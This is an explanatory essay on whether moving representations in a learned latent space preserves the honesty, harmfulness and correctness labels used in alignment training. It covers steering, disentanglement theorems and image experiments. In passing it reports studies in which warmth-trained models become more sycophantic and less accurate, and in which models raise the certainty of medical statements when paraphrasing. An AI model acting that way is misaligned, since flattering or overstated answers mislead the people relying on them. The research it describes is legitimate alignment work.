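# Can a Move in a Learned Latent Space Be Trusted to Leave Honesty, Harmfulness and Correctness Unchanged?

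## What a move in latent space is and when it leaves values unchanged

Data augmentation makes new training examples from old ones. For example, a developer with a thousand labelled photographs of cats and dogs can double the dataset by flipping each one left to right and keeping its label, since a mirrored cat is still a cat. In latent space augmentation, the developer instead edits the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent a photograph or sentence, and again keeps the old label.

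Developers of language models have good reason to want to reuse labels this way. Labels for alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) often come from people who judge whether an answer is honest, harmful or correct, which is slow and expensive. Shifting a list of numbers is fast and takes almost no computation. Anyone can see that a mirrored picture of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can tell by looking at a shifted list of numbers whether the answer it represents is still honest. That depends on the network, and the original label cannot establish it.

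### Representations, encoders and decoders

A neural network turns its input into vectors (long lists of numbers) and computes with them. An input's representation at a given layer is the vector that stands for it there, and the network's latent space is the space of all such vectors. In a language model, these vectors are also called activations, and there is one for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. A latent direction is a fixed vector in this space. A move is any shift of a representation, whether along a chosen direction or by random noise.

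An encoder is a network that maps an example to a vector, and a decoder maps the vector back to an example. Train the two together to reproduce their own input and the result is an autoencoder. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds some blur. Its encoder outputs a small cloud of points, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate, and the decoder has to rebuild the example from a point drawn at random from the cloud. Training minimises

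reconstruction error + β · D_KL(cloud ‖ standard normal distribution),

where D_KL measures how far the cloud departs from a standard bell curve and β sets how much that departure counts. The random draw pushes neighbouring points to decode to similar examples, which is what makes VAEs attractive for augmentation. "Similar" here means similar by the reconstruction error, though. Nothing in the formula mentions honesty, and a VAE can do well on it while blurring a small detail on which a label depends.

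Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the hope behind much work of this kind. Images vary by a few underlying factors, such as pose and lighting, and a disentangled representation keeps each factor in its own few coordinates, so that one could change the lighting and leave the pose alone. Entanglement is the opposite case: a move meant to change one property also changes another. (No method can guarantee to avoid it from unlabelled data alone, without further assumptions.)

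### Preference pairs, reward models and steering

Much alignment data takes the form of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. A reward model learns from such pairs to give each response a score. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, give the usual training loss for a pair as

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, r the score, and σ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens, and it depends on nothing but that gap. Add ten points to both scores and the loss stays where it was.

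Steering means adding a vector to a language model's activations, or removing one, while the model runs. In the simplest version, an activation h becomes h + m·v, where v is a latent direction and m is the strength. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines the most common choice of v, the difference of means. The model runs on two contrasting sets of prompts, and v is the average activation on one set minus the average on the other. A typical pair is harmful and harmless requests, the example given in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025).

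Steering along a direction and augmenting along it use the same arithmetic. After steering, the model continues generating text from the altered activation, whereas in augmentation the developer saves the altered vector as training data. So if steering toward one property also disturbs another, that is evidence that augmentation can do the same, at least for the same model, layer and direction.

### The augmentation recipe

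DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Dataset Augmentation in Feature Space*, set out an early version of the recipe:

1. Encode a labelled example as a vector.
2. Move the vector.
3. Decode it into a new example, or use the vector directly as training input.
4. Give it the label of the example it came from.
5. Train on the old and new examples together.

The copied label is an inherited label, meaning that nobody judges the altered example again. The two researchers tried several moves on 8,800 recordings of spoken Arabic digits, where the label is the digit the speaker said. Without augmentation, their classifier got 1.36% of the test recordings wrong. Random noise reduced that error rate to 1.10%, and extrapolation, which pushes a vector away from a neighbour of the same class, reduced it to 0.74%. Interpolation, which places a new vector halfway between two members of a class, gave a higher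 error rate than no augmentation, at 1.57% for near neighbours and 1.82% for random pairs.

So the recipe can work, but DeVries and Taylor warn that a noisy vector may no longer resemble its original class, or any class. Their error rates do not show how often that happened, because test error can fall even when some inherited labels are wrong, if the other examples help enough. The flip rate, which is the share of altered examples whose inherited label is wrong, must be measured separately.

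More recent versions differ a lot in how much anyone knows about the move beforehand. *Controllable Latent Space Augmentation for Digital Pathology* (2025) trains a generator to imitate standard image edits, such as a hue shift, on the vectors. A person can check a hue shift in advance by looking at the picture. Tao and colleagues apply the approach to preference pairs in LENS, which adds random noise in a VAE's latent space. There is no comparable way to see in advance what the noise does to a sentence.

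### The condition for soundness

A value-relevant attribute is a property on which an alignment label depends, here mainly honesty, harmfulness and correctness. Write V for such an attribute, x for the original example and x′ for the altered one. The inherited label is sound if

V(x′) = V(x) for every V on which the label depends.

Everything else about x may change. Exact equality is too strict for attributes that come in degrees, and in practice a developer would accept a change too small to alter the label. The condition is still demanding because it must hold for every one of these attributes, so a move that keeps an answer correct and harmless but makes it less honest fails.

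The notation V(x′) is awkward because people judge the honesty of texts, not vectors. If the developer decodes the moved vector into text, someone can read x′ and check it. If the vector goes straight into training, there is no text to read, and V(x′) can at best mean the honesty of what the vector would decode to, or of what the model would write from it.

Preference data seems to need less than the full condition: the label on a pair records only which response is better, so it is enough that the better response stay better. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement prevents migraines, and no trial has tested it. Response A is "No trial has tested this, so nobody knows." Response B is "Many people find that it helps." A careful judge scores their honesty at 0.9 and 0.6. A move then makes both responses more upbeat, so that A becomes "The early signs are encouraging" (0.5) and B becomes "It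 prevents most migraines" (0.2). Both responses are now misleading, but the preference label is still correct because A still scores 0.3 higher than B. If the reward model's scores for the two responses drop by equal amounts, its loss does not change either.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the altered responses. If a reward model is trained only on pairs whose two members moved together, the label is true and does no direct harm, though the model can't learn from such a pair that the old A was better than the new one. If the developer reuses the altered A as an example of an honest answer, that label is false. Labels can also be wrong when altered responses are paired with unaltered ones, as they are in LENS. For example, if the altered A, at 0.5, is paired with the original B, at 0.6, the supposedly worse response is the more honest of the two. Keeping V fixed prevents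 these errors, but keeping only the order within each moved pair does not.

### One medical answer and three small edits

A value-irrelevant feature is a property that can change in a given context without changing any value-relevant attribute. Most of the difficulty comes from the qualification about context. For example, an answer to an adult with a headache might read, "This is probably a tension headache. You can take 500 mg of paracetamol." The dose is ordinary. According to the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, a dose is one or two 500 mg tablets, with no more than eight tablets in 24 hours.

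Suppose the first change is to a warmer tone, so that the answer opens with "I'm sorry, that sounds miserable" and then gives the same two sentences. The diagnosis, hedge and dose are unchanged, so tone is value-irrelevant in this answer. It might not be in another, because a soothing reply to someone who has just swallowed twelve tablets can make an emergency sound minor.

Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models on real conversations whose responses had been rewritten to sound warmer, with the aim of keeping the content. Errors on MedQA, a set of medical questions, rose by 8.6 percentage points. Training on cold rewrites of the same conversations did no comparable damage. Some of the warm rewrites may have been inaccurate,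 or they may all have been faithful and training on them still taught the models more than tone. The soundness condition guards only against unfaithful rewrites, so training on a dataset can have unwelcome effects even if every rewrite in it meets the condition.

The next edit deletes "probably" from the headache answer, which then asserts a diagnosis that nobody has made. This makes the answer less honest, even if the headache does turn out to be a tension headache. The same deletion would improve "Paris is probably the capital of France". Language models often make this edit when told to keep the meaning. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from radiology reports, and the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty in 24% to 38% of cases. For scientific findings rewritten as news, the figure reached 75%. Most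 of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found much the same when three models summarised or simplified clinical documents. Without a special instruction, the output kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time. In their example, "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" may call for immediate treatment. The study tested rewrites of text, not moves in latent space, but its results are a reason to be cautious about letting a language model decide which sentences mean the same.

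Finally, changing 500 mg to 5,000 mg makes the answer both incorrect and harmful. A single dose now exceeds the NHS limit of 4,000 mg for a whole day, and too much paracetamol can damage the liver. The mistake is realistic, since *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* describes tenfold dosing errors that come from a misplaced decimal point. The same change to a feather's weight in a short story would leave every label unchanged.

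Even a short move in latent space may not be safe, because a tenfold change in dose may cover only a short distance. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into one vector, on phrases such as "5 meters". They ranked the phrases by closeness in latent space and by closeness in physical size. The agreement between the two rankings averaged 0.36, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the best model reached 0.50. In two popular models, "2.5 kilograms" was closer to "7.5 kilograms" than to "3 kilograms", apparently because spelling affects the vectors more than size does.

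*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test of 13 embedding models. Each model was given a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, with one answer that said 20% and another that said 5%. The right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, and with four-digit numbers the result was at chance. The inner layers of a chat model may well separate numbers better than this, but keeping the move short does not by itself keep the dose safe.

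### Three ways a move can fail

A move can break the soundness condition because its direction is mixed, because the step is too large, or because it ends outside the region where the model's representations normally lie. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

Suppose a developer builds a warmth direction by difference of means, and the warm examples happen to hedge less than the cold ones. The direction then encodes somewhat less hedging as well as more warmth, because subtracting the means keeps every average difference between the two sets. If a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads one attribute from activations) scores honesty as w·h, where h is the activation, then adding m times the direction v to h changes the score by m(w·v), which is zero only when v is at right angles to w. A smaller step shrinks the side effect and the intended effect by the same factor,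 so it may preserve the label, but only by making the new example nearly a copy of the old one.

A direction that works well over short distances can also work badly over long ones. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered two open models at many strengths m and separately measured the pull toward the target concept and the models' ability to reply coherently and relevantly. The pull grew roughly in proportion to m at first, then levelled off. Coherence was best near m = 0 and declined as m moved away from zero in either direction.

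Effective steps can be very long indeed. In two selected settings, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with the change that activations undergo naturally when the model goes from one task state to the other. The vectors that worked were 77 times the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times in a Llama model. Vectors of natural size had almost no effect. (Their aim was to force a different answer, which augmentation usually does not need, so these figures are no estimate of the step an augmenter would take.)

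The damage also does not have to grow smoothly with the size of the step. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that natural activations sit in basins, regions that the later layers compress, so the network partly undoes small disturbances. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers occupy different basins, and pushing the activation at a single token position into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. They studied refusal and choice of language, not honesty. If honesty works the same way, an inherited label could stay correct over a range of step sizes and then suddenly become wrong.

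The remaining failure is that a move can leave the region where natural activations lie, even when the step is modest and the direction is clean. In tasks such as naming the day four days after Monday, natural activations lie along a curved surface, or manifold, and a straight line from one day to another leaves that surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that paths along the surface produced outputs much closer to natural ones than straight paths did.

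Matching the mean and covariance of real activations is not enough either. Finlayson and colleagues drew synthetic activations from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and could still tell the two apart by how much a vector's length grew from layer to layer. At the best layers, this test scored between 0.965 and 0.997 in three models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a problem for any method that creates new vectors by sampling from a fitted Gaussian.

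Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt could produce. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so natural activations are finitely many points in a continuous space, and shifting one of them will practically never land exactly on another. The theorem rules out only exact matches, so it applies to a shift of one part in a billion as much as to a large one. A vector extremely close to a natural one is, for most purposes, as good as natural. The result matters mainly when a developer trains on the moved vector without decoding it. Strictly speaking, no prompt produces that vector, so a person has no prompt to read and must infer the vector's honesty from what the model does with it.

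## What can be proved about separating factors, with and without labels

To change an answer's tone without changing its honesty, a developer needs a latent direction that encodes tone and nothing value-relevant. The easy way to look for one is to train an autoencoder on many unlabelled answers and hope that tone ends up in its own coordinate. A theorem from 2019 shows that unlabelled answers alone can't justify that hope, and other theorems establish what extra information would. All of these theorems assume idealised data, usually in unlimited supply, so they describe what a developer could know in the best case.

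### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, suppose that d underlying factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) vary independently of one another, and that a generator turns them into the data x. If there are at least two factors and their distribution has a density, then infinitely many one-to-one functions f exist such that

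- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

We can instead treat u = f(z) as the underlying factors. A second generator, which undoes f and then applies the original generator, produces the same data with the same probabilities. A learner given only x can't determine which generator produced it. But a change in any single z changes every u, so a representation that separates the z's perfectly must mix the u's, and vice versa.

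The proof builds f explicitly:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile. The factors are now independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has that percentile in a standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent standard normals, and each still depends on only one of the originals.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. A cloud of independent standard normals is perfectly round, so turning it leaves its distribution as it was, while every coordinate becomes a mixture of all the others.
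4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which gives the coordinates their original distributions back.

There are infinitely many suitable matrices for step 3, and each gives a different f.

### Honesty and tone, rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose that answers vary in only two ways, honesty z₁ and warmth of tone z₂, and that these are independent standard normals. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

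u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normals too, and a model built on them fits the data exactly as well as one built on honesty and tone.

Suppose the developer's autoencoder has found the u's. Answers get warmer as u₂ rises, so the developer calls u₂ "tone" and uses it for augmentation. Solving the equations for the true factors gives z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, so a unit step in u₂ raises warmth by 0.71 and lowers honesty by 0.71. If an answer counts as honest whenever z₁ is above zero, the step makes the inherited label wrong for every answer with honesty between 0 and 0.71, which is 26% of all answers and 52% of the honest ones.

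An angle of 45 degrees is only one possibility. At an angle θ, a unit step changes honesty by sin θ, which is only 0.09 at 5 degrees. A developer would accept 5 degrees, but every angle fits the data equally well, so the developer can't tell from the fit which one the autoencoder has found.

The 2019 theorem covers only independent factors, and honesty and tone are probably not independent in real text. However, *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that the factors remain undetermined under any single fixed distribution, even one in which they are correlated.

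### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not imply that every learned representation is entangled. A training method may have inductive biases, meaning built-in leanings toward some of the solutions that fit equally well, and these may happen to lead it to the true factors. Locatello and colleagues conclude that biases are needed in both the method and the data; that is, the method must lean toward a particular set of solutions, and the data must be of a kind for which those solutions are right.

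So a tone direction found without labels may change only tone, but the developer can't confirm this from the unlabelled data. In the same paper's training runs on images, good models could not be identified without labels either. It is also hard to name a bias of text autoencoders that would favour separate axes for honesty and warmth over two axes that each blend them. Reconstruction error is low when the words are reproduced correctly, and either pair of axes can allow that.

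Steering vectors have a version of the same problem, which *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses formally. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a vector that reliably produces politeness or refusal may still entangle several concepts.

### What labels on one factor can guarantee

A factor is identifiable if the available data determine it up to harmless ambiguities, such as its scale or its position in the list of coordinates. Augmentation needs moves that leave the value-relevant factors unchanged, which does not require every factor to be identifiable. One existing theorem fits this need well.

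Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, split disentanglement into two properties. Let Z₁ be the latent coordinate assigned to honesty. Z₁ is *consistent* with honesty if changing the other coordinates while Z₁ stays fixed never changes honesty. It is *restricted* to honesty if changing Z₁ alone changes only honesty. Neither property implies the other. An inherited honesty label depends on consistency, because the developer plans to keep Z₁ fixed and change the other coordinates.

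Shu and colleagues prove that any of three kinds of supervision guarantees consistency:

- labels that give the factor's value for each example,
- pairs of examples known to share the factor's value, and
- random pairs with a note of which example has more of the factor.

The same supervision does not guarantee restrictiveness. A counterexample adds a third independent standard normal factor, length z₃, sets u₁ = z₁, and rotates the pair (z₂, z₃) by an angle equal to z₁ to get u₂ and u₃. The three u's are again independent standard normals. Honesty labels match u₁ perfectly, and no move in u₂ or u₃ affects honesty. But changing u₁ while holding u₂ and u₃ fixed rotates (z₂, z₃), so tone and length change as well. This model can therefore be used safely to vary the other factors while keeping the honesty label, but it is useless as a control for honesty.

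The guarantees also combine. If a single model has one coordinate consistent with honesty, another with harmfulness and a third with correctness, then holding those three fixed and moving the other coordinates preserves all three attributes. In principle, nobody has to label tone, length or any other value-irrelevant feature.

The theorem assumes that the data determine every factor exactly and that the trained model reproduces the joint distribution of data and supervision perfectly. Consistency covers only moves that keep the other coordinates within the model's own distribution. Arbitrary noise can push a vector outside that region, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

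### Pairs that share unknown factors

The second kind of supervision on that list requires someone to know that two answers are equally honest. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, show that pairs can be enough even when nobody knows which factors the two examples share. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The factors are independent and have identical continuous distributions.
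- The generator is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- Exactly k factors change within each pair, and the learner knows k.
- The shared factors vary enough from pair to pair. For every factor, there must be some chance that two randomly drawn pairs have that factor, and no other, in common among the ones they keep fixed.

With unlimited data, every model that meets these conditions and matches the distribution of pairs has one coordinate for each true factor. The coordinates may be in any order, and each may be a linear or nonlinear rescaling of its factor.

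The rotation example shows why pairs help. If two answers both have honesty 1, but one has warmth 0 and the other has warmth 2, only one true factor differs between them. Both rotated coordinates change, though, with u₁ going from 0.71 to 2.12 and u₂ from −0.71 to 0.71. Under a model built on the u's, exactly one u would change in each pair, which does not match the real pairs.

For alignment data, the last condition may be the hardest to meet. If honesty and correctness always change together, no set of pairs can separate them. The data would need to include sincere mistakes and true but misleading answers, and a dataset made by asking a model to write good and bad answers might contain few of either.

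The theorem doesn't determine the order of the coordinates, so someone must still find out which one corresponds to honesty, though that may take few labels. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) reports that imprecise labels on 0.01% to 0.5% of the examples were enough to train and select disentangled representations on seven image datasets.

### Auxiliary labels

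Another route uses side information about each example, such as its source or when it was created. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) gives an early theorem of this kind, and Khemakhem and colleagues extended the approach to VAEs. The distribution of the factors has to vary with the side information, but the side information does not have to measure any factor directly.

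Suppose that each answer comes with the name of the website it appeared on. Khemakhem and colleagues require the factors to be independent within each website, with distributions from a standard family (the exponential family, which includes the normal). Different factor values must give different data, apart from noise. With n factors and k adjustable parameters per factor, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 websites that differ in enough ways. If the factors are honesty and tone, each with its own mean and variance on each site, this means at least five websites. The factors can then be recovered up to a linear mixture, and some further conditions remove the mixture.

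Those further conditions matter because the 45-degree rotation is itself a linear mixture. If websites differ only in their average honesty and average warmth, the rotated model still fits, since u₁ and u₂ are independent normals with variance 1 and shifted means on every site. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the mixture cannot be resolved in this case. Differences in variance do resolve it. On a site where honesty has variance 4 and warmth has variance 1, the covariance of u₁ and u₂ is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent and the rotated model no longer fits.

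Website names are easy to obtain, which makes this approach attractive. But independence within each site is a strong assumption. If the warmer answers on a medical forum also contain less hedging, honesty and warmth are correlated there, and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also covers only continuous data. The published paper claimed to extend it to discrete data, such as text, but the researchers later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations still suggest that the approach may work for discrete data.

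### Known interventions

A developer who can set a factor to a chosen value has more information for separating the factors. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) studies data in which one factor is fixed while the others vary. The learner only has to find a coordinate that stays constant on that dataset, and does not need to know which factor is fixed or at what value.

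The first step of the proof assumes that the generator is a polynomial of known degree whose terms can be told apart in the data. If an autoencoder with a polynomial decoder of the same degree then reconstructs the data perfectly, its learned coordinates match the true factors up to a linear map and a shift. In the two-factor example, each learned coordinate therefore has the form e·z₁ + a·z₂ + b. The second step uses a set of answers that all have the same honesty. Training requires one learned coordinate to be constant on this set. Warmth still varies there, so a must be 0 for that coordinate. This leaves e·z₁ + b, which is honesty up to scale and shift.

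Unlike the theorems on pairs and side information, this one does not require the factors to be independent. A factor's value can be fixed by an experiment or by selecting existing examples that share it. For example, a set of answers that careful judges all rated fully honest would nearly meet the requirement.

If the developer uses a weaker intervention, which changes how a factor varies without fixing its value, the learned coordinates may still mix small groups of factors. If the generator is not a polynomial, recovery is only approximate and requires many datasets per factor, each with the factor fixed at a different value. No one has shown that a language model's map from honesty and tone to text is even approximately polynomial.

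### Extensions to language models

Two more recent results apply directly to language models. Both replace the general generator with the simpler assumption that a model's activations represent concepts linearly.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept by a direction a in latent space, with a·Z as the amount of the concept in an example Z. The learner gets a general dataset and several filtered ones, each selected for a particular amount of some concept. Under mild conditions, n + 2 such datasets are enough to recover n one-dimensional concepts, however many other factors the data contain. Honesty, harmfulness and correctness would need five, if each really is one-dimensional. The theorem recovers a way to measure the chosen concepts and leaves everything else undetermined. This suits augmentation, because a developer could reject any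 move that changes the three measurements.

The filtering may contain errors, but they must be independent of everything else about the example. Human judges may well break this condition. If they tend to mistake a confident tone for honesty, their errors depend on tone, and the recovered "honesty" will include some confidence. Rajendran and colleagues also applied their ideas to truthfulness in LLaMA, an open language model from Meta. Their preliminary experiments improved its answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. However, they assumed that the model already represented truth linearly, so the experiments don't test that assumption.

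Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, describe a method that needs no labels for which concepts differ between two texts. They train an autoencoder on the difference between the two texts' activations, so that it represents each difference with as few concept changes as possible. In one of their examples, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes three concepts and keeps two.

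The guarantee has four assumptions. Activations must be a linear function of the concepts, and the concepts that vary within pairs must have linearly independent directions. The concept changes must not follow the same linear relation in every pair, as they would if one concept always changed by exactly twice as much as another. Finally, for any two varying concepts, some pairs must change the first but not the second, and the size of the changes must vary continuously. The method then recovers a steering vector for each varying concept, up to order and scale. It rules out rotated solutions because they need more concept changes on average to describe the same differences.

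Of the results so far, this one is the closest to a method a developer could use on an existing chat model, but it depends heavily on where the pairs come from. If a language model writes the pairs and removes a hedge every time it makes a sentence warmer, the data contain no example of warmth changing alone, and the method can't separate warmth from hedging.

### Content and style

In all the results above, the learner works from examples that someone collected or selected. Augmentation can also produce the pairs, and *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves what a learner can recover from them.

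They divide the latent factors into two blocks, z = (c, s). The content c is everything that the augmentation always leaves unchanged. The style s is everything that it may change. An original example is x = f(c, s), and its augmented version is x̃ = f(c, s̃), with the same content and partly new style. The factors may depend on each other, and content may influence style, so an honest answer could tend to be longer. Style may not influence content. (The soothing reply to someone who has swallowed twelve tablets breaks this rule, because there a change of tone changes how harmful the answer is.)

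The theorem also has technical conditions:

- f is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The factors are continuous, and nearly every combination of values is possible.
- Each style factor has some chance of changing, and the possible changes include small ones in any direction.
- The learner knows how many content factors there are.

The learner trains an encoder g, with one output per content factor, to minimise

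E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the encodings of an example and its augmented version. The second, H, is the entropy of the encodings, or how widely they spread out. If g used any style factor, some augmentation would change that factor and make the two encodings differ, so minimizing the first term removes style. An encoder that gave every input the same vector would also make the first term zero, but the entropy term rules that out. The best encoder spreads its outputs as widely as it can using content alone, which requires keeping all the content.

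Formally, g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The encoding contains all the information about content and no information about style beyond what can be inferred from content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this block-identifiability. Block-identifiability doesn't separate the content factors from one another, so honesty and correctness could be mixed inside the content block. This mixing doesn't matter for keeping labels unchanged, as long as the whole block stays fixed.

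A second version of the theorem suits latent augmentation better. It uses an invertible encoder, which keeps all the information about x, and requires only the first few coordinates to agree across each pair. Those coordinates then hold the content. A developer could freeze them, change the others and invert the encoder, and the result would have the same content as the original, provided some real example could produce the new vector.

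Results on synthetic data mostly matched the theorem's predictions. With five content and five style factors, the encodings explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. They explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in style when all the factors were independent, but 37% when factors were correlated within each block, and 80% when style also depended on content. The 37% cannot come from content, since the two blocks were still unrelated in that run, so the encodings apparently kept some information about style. Much of the 80% may be harmless, because style that depends on content in this way can be predicted fairly well from content alone. A probe's success in predicting tone from an honesty coordinate is therefore not, on its own, evidence of entanglement.

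The results were less clear-cut for rendered pictures of three-dimensional objects. Distorting a picture's colours never changes which object it shows, so the object's class should count as content. Yet when the encoder was trained with colour distortion alone, a classifier that read the class from its encodings scored only 0.42. The classifier scored 1.00 when the researchers instead changed the hue factors directly in the generator. Their explanation is that colour distortion adds variation the original pictures never had, and that the encoder can meet its training objective by encoding other stable features instead of the class. An encoder can therefore lose an attribute even if the augmentation preserves it in every example.

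### The circularity

The theorem defines content as whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged. It can't be used to find out whether honesty is content, because the developer already decided this by choosing the augmentation.

Suppose the augmentation rewrites medical answers in a warmer tone and sometimes turns "This is probably a tension headache" into "This is a tension headache". Because the augmentation can change the degree of certainty, certainty counts as style. The best encoder gives both sentences the same vector, so a reward model that receives only this vector can't score the honest one higher. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the encoder discards style. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would make the encoder discard certainty more reliably, and the training loss would stay low throughout.

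The theorem requires only that a style factor have some positive probability of changing, however small. An encoder trained on a finite sample may well ignore very rare changes, but the paraphrases that Belem and colleagues studied altered certainty far too often to count as rare.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the choice of augmentation implicitly fixes which factors count as content and which as style, and they advise particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging. This implicit choice is a bigger problem for honesty than for most image attributes, because a missing "probably" is easy to overlook.

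Only evidence from outside the latent space can remove this circularity. If people check a sample of augmented texts and confirm that honesty was unchanged in each, the developer can use those pairs to train an encoder to identify which coordinates to hold fixed, and then make many more moves without checking them. This still requires labels, but a limited number of them might support a much larger number of moves. If the developer instead makes the pairs by moving vectors in latent space and assumes that the moves preserved honesty, the encoder will learn that assumption, whether or not it is true.

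### What supervision could exist for honesty, harmfulness and correctness

Preference pairs already exist in large numbers, but they don't meet the conditions of the theorem of Shu and colleagues. The theorem needs random pairs ranked by a single factor, while a preference label ranks two responses to the same prompt by how good they are overall. Suppose that raters value honesty and warmth equally. Their rankings then follow z₁ + z₂, which is u₁ multiplied by √2. Training on these rankings would give the developer a coordinate for u₁ and a guarantee that moves in u₂ leave that coordinate unchanged. Each unit of u₂ would still lower honesty by 0.71. After such a move, the inherited preference label would be right because the raters' overall verdict has not changed, but an inherited honesty label could be wrong. Protecting honesty requires asking raters about it separately.

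Correctness is the easiest of the three attributes to supervise, at least where it can be checked mechanically, as with a program's tests or an arithmetic answer. A developer can pair two differently worded solutions that reach the same result, or change one number and know that the solution is now wrong. In other fields, someone has to look up the facts. Even where a mechanical check exists, correctness is often binary, whereas the theorems on pairs, side information, interventions and content all assume continuous factors.

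Judges can label answers for harmfulness, and a large set of answers that they all consider harmless would serve as a dataset with that factor held fixed. The judges would have to see the whole conversation, since harm depends on context. Harmfulness may also be more than one factor. An insult and a recipe for poison are harmful in different ways, and supervision by ranking works only for a factor with one natural order.

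Honesty is the hardest of the three factors to separate, because most of these theorems require the data to determine the factors, and a text may not determine how honest it is. "This is a tension headache" is honest from a doctor who has examined the patient and reached that conclusion, but dishonest from a model that is guessing. A judge who sees only the sentence can rate its accuracy or apparent candour, so a representation trained on those ratings will preserve one of those properties rather than honesty.

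There are partial ways around this. A developer could take questions that a model answers consistently and correctly when asked plainly, then instruct it to argue for the opposite. This gives pairs in which honesty changes for a known reason, although the instruction will probably also change the answer's tone and confidence. Pairs in which honesty stays the same are easier to get, because people can compare two wordings of one answer, given in the same situation, and check that both make the same claims with the same hedges. It may also help to treat the model's activations as the data instead of its text. If the activations contain information about what the model believes, they could determine honesty when the text alone does not.

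## Experiments on images with known factors

The theorems describe what a learner could recover from ideal data. Researchers first studied what ordinary training recovers from real data by using images, because their true factors are the easiest to know. If a program draws a red cube at a chosen angle, the program's settings are the true factors, and a researcher can compare them with the learned coordinates one by one. Photographs have no such settings, but anyone can see whether a person is wearing glasses. There is no comparable record of how honest a paragraph is. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and the networks were small by today's standards.

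### Fourteen thousand autoencoders

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained six kinds of VAE without labels on eight image datasets. Each kind adds its own penalty to the usual loss to encourage separate factors. They trained each kind on each dataset with every combination of six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which fix the random numbers used in training, such as the network's starting weights. All 14,400 models had the same network design and ten latent coordinates.

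They then scored every model against the true factors. One of their measures, the mutual information gap, compares the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor and takes the difference between them. A high score means that the factor is encoded mainly in one coordinate.

On average, the kind of VAE explained 37% of the variation in scores. The kind and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a good seed more than made up for a poor setting. So two developers could run the same code on the same pictures with different seeds, and one might get a coordinate for colour while the other got a blend of colour and shape. A published result in which one VAE separated its factors is therefore weak evidence that the next VAE will.

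The penalties mostly kept the coordinates uncorrelated in points drawn at random from the encoder's clouds. But researchers usually use the centre of the cloud as the representation, and the centres' coordinates often remained correlated. For two of the six methods, a stronger penalty made the centres' coordinates much more correlated.

### Choosing a model without labels

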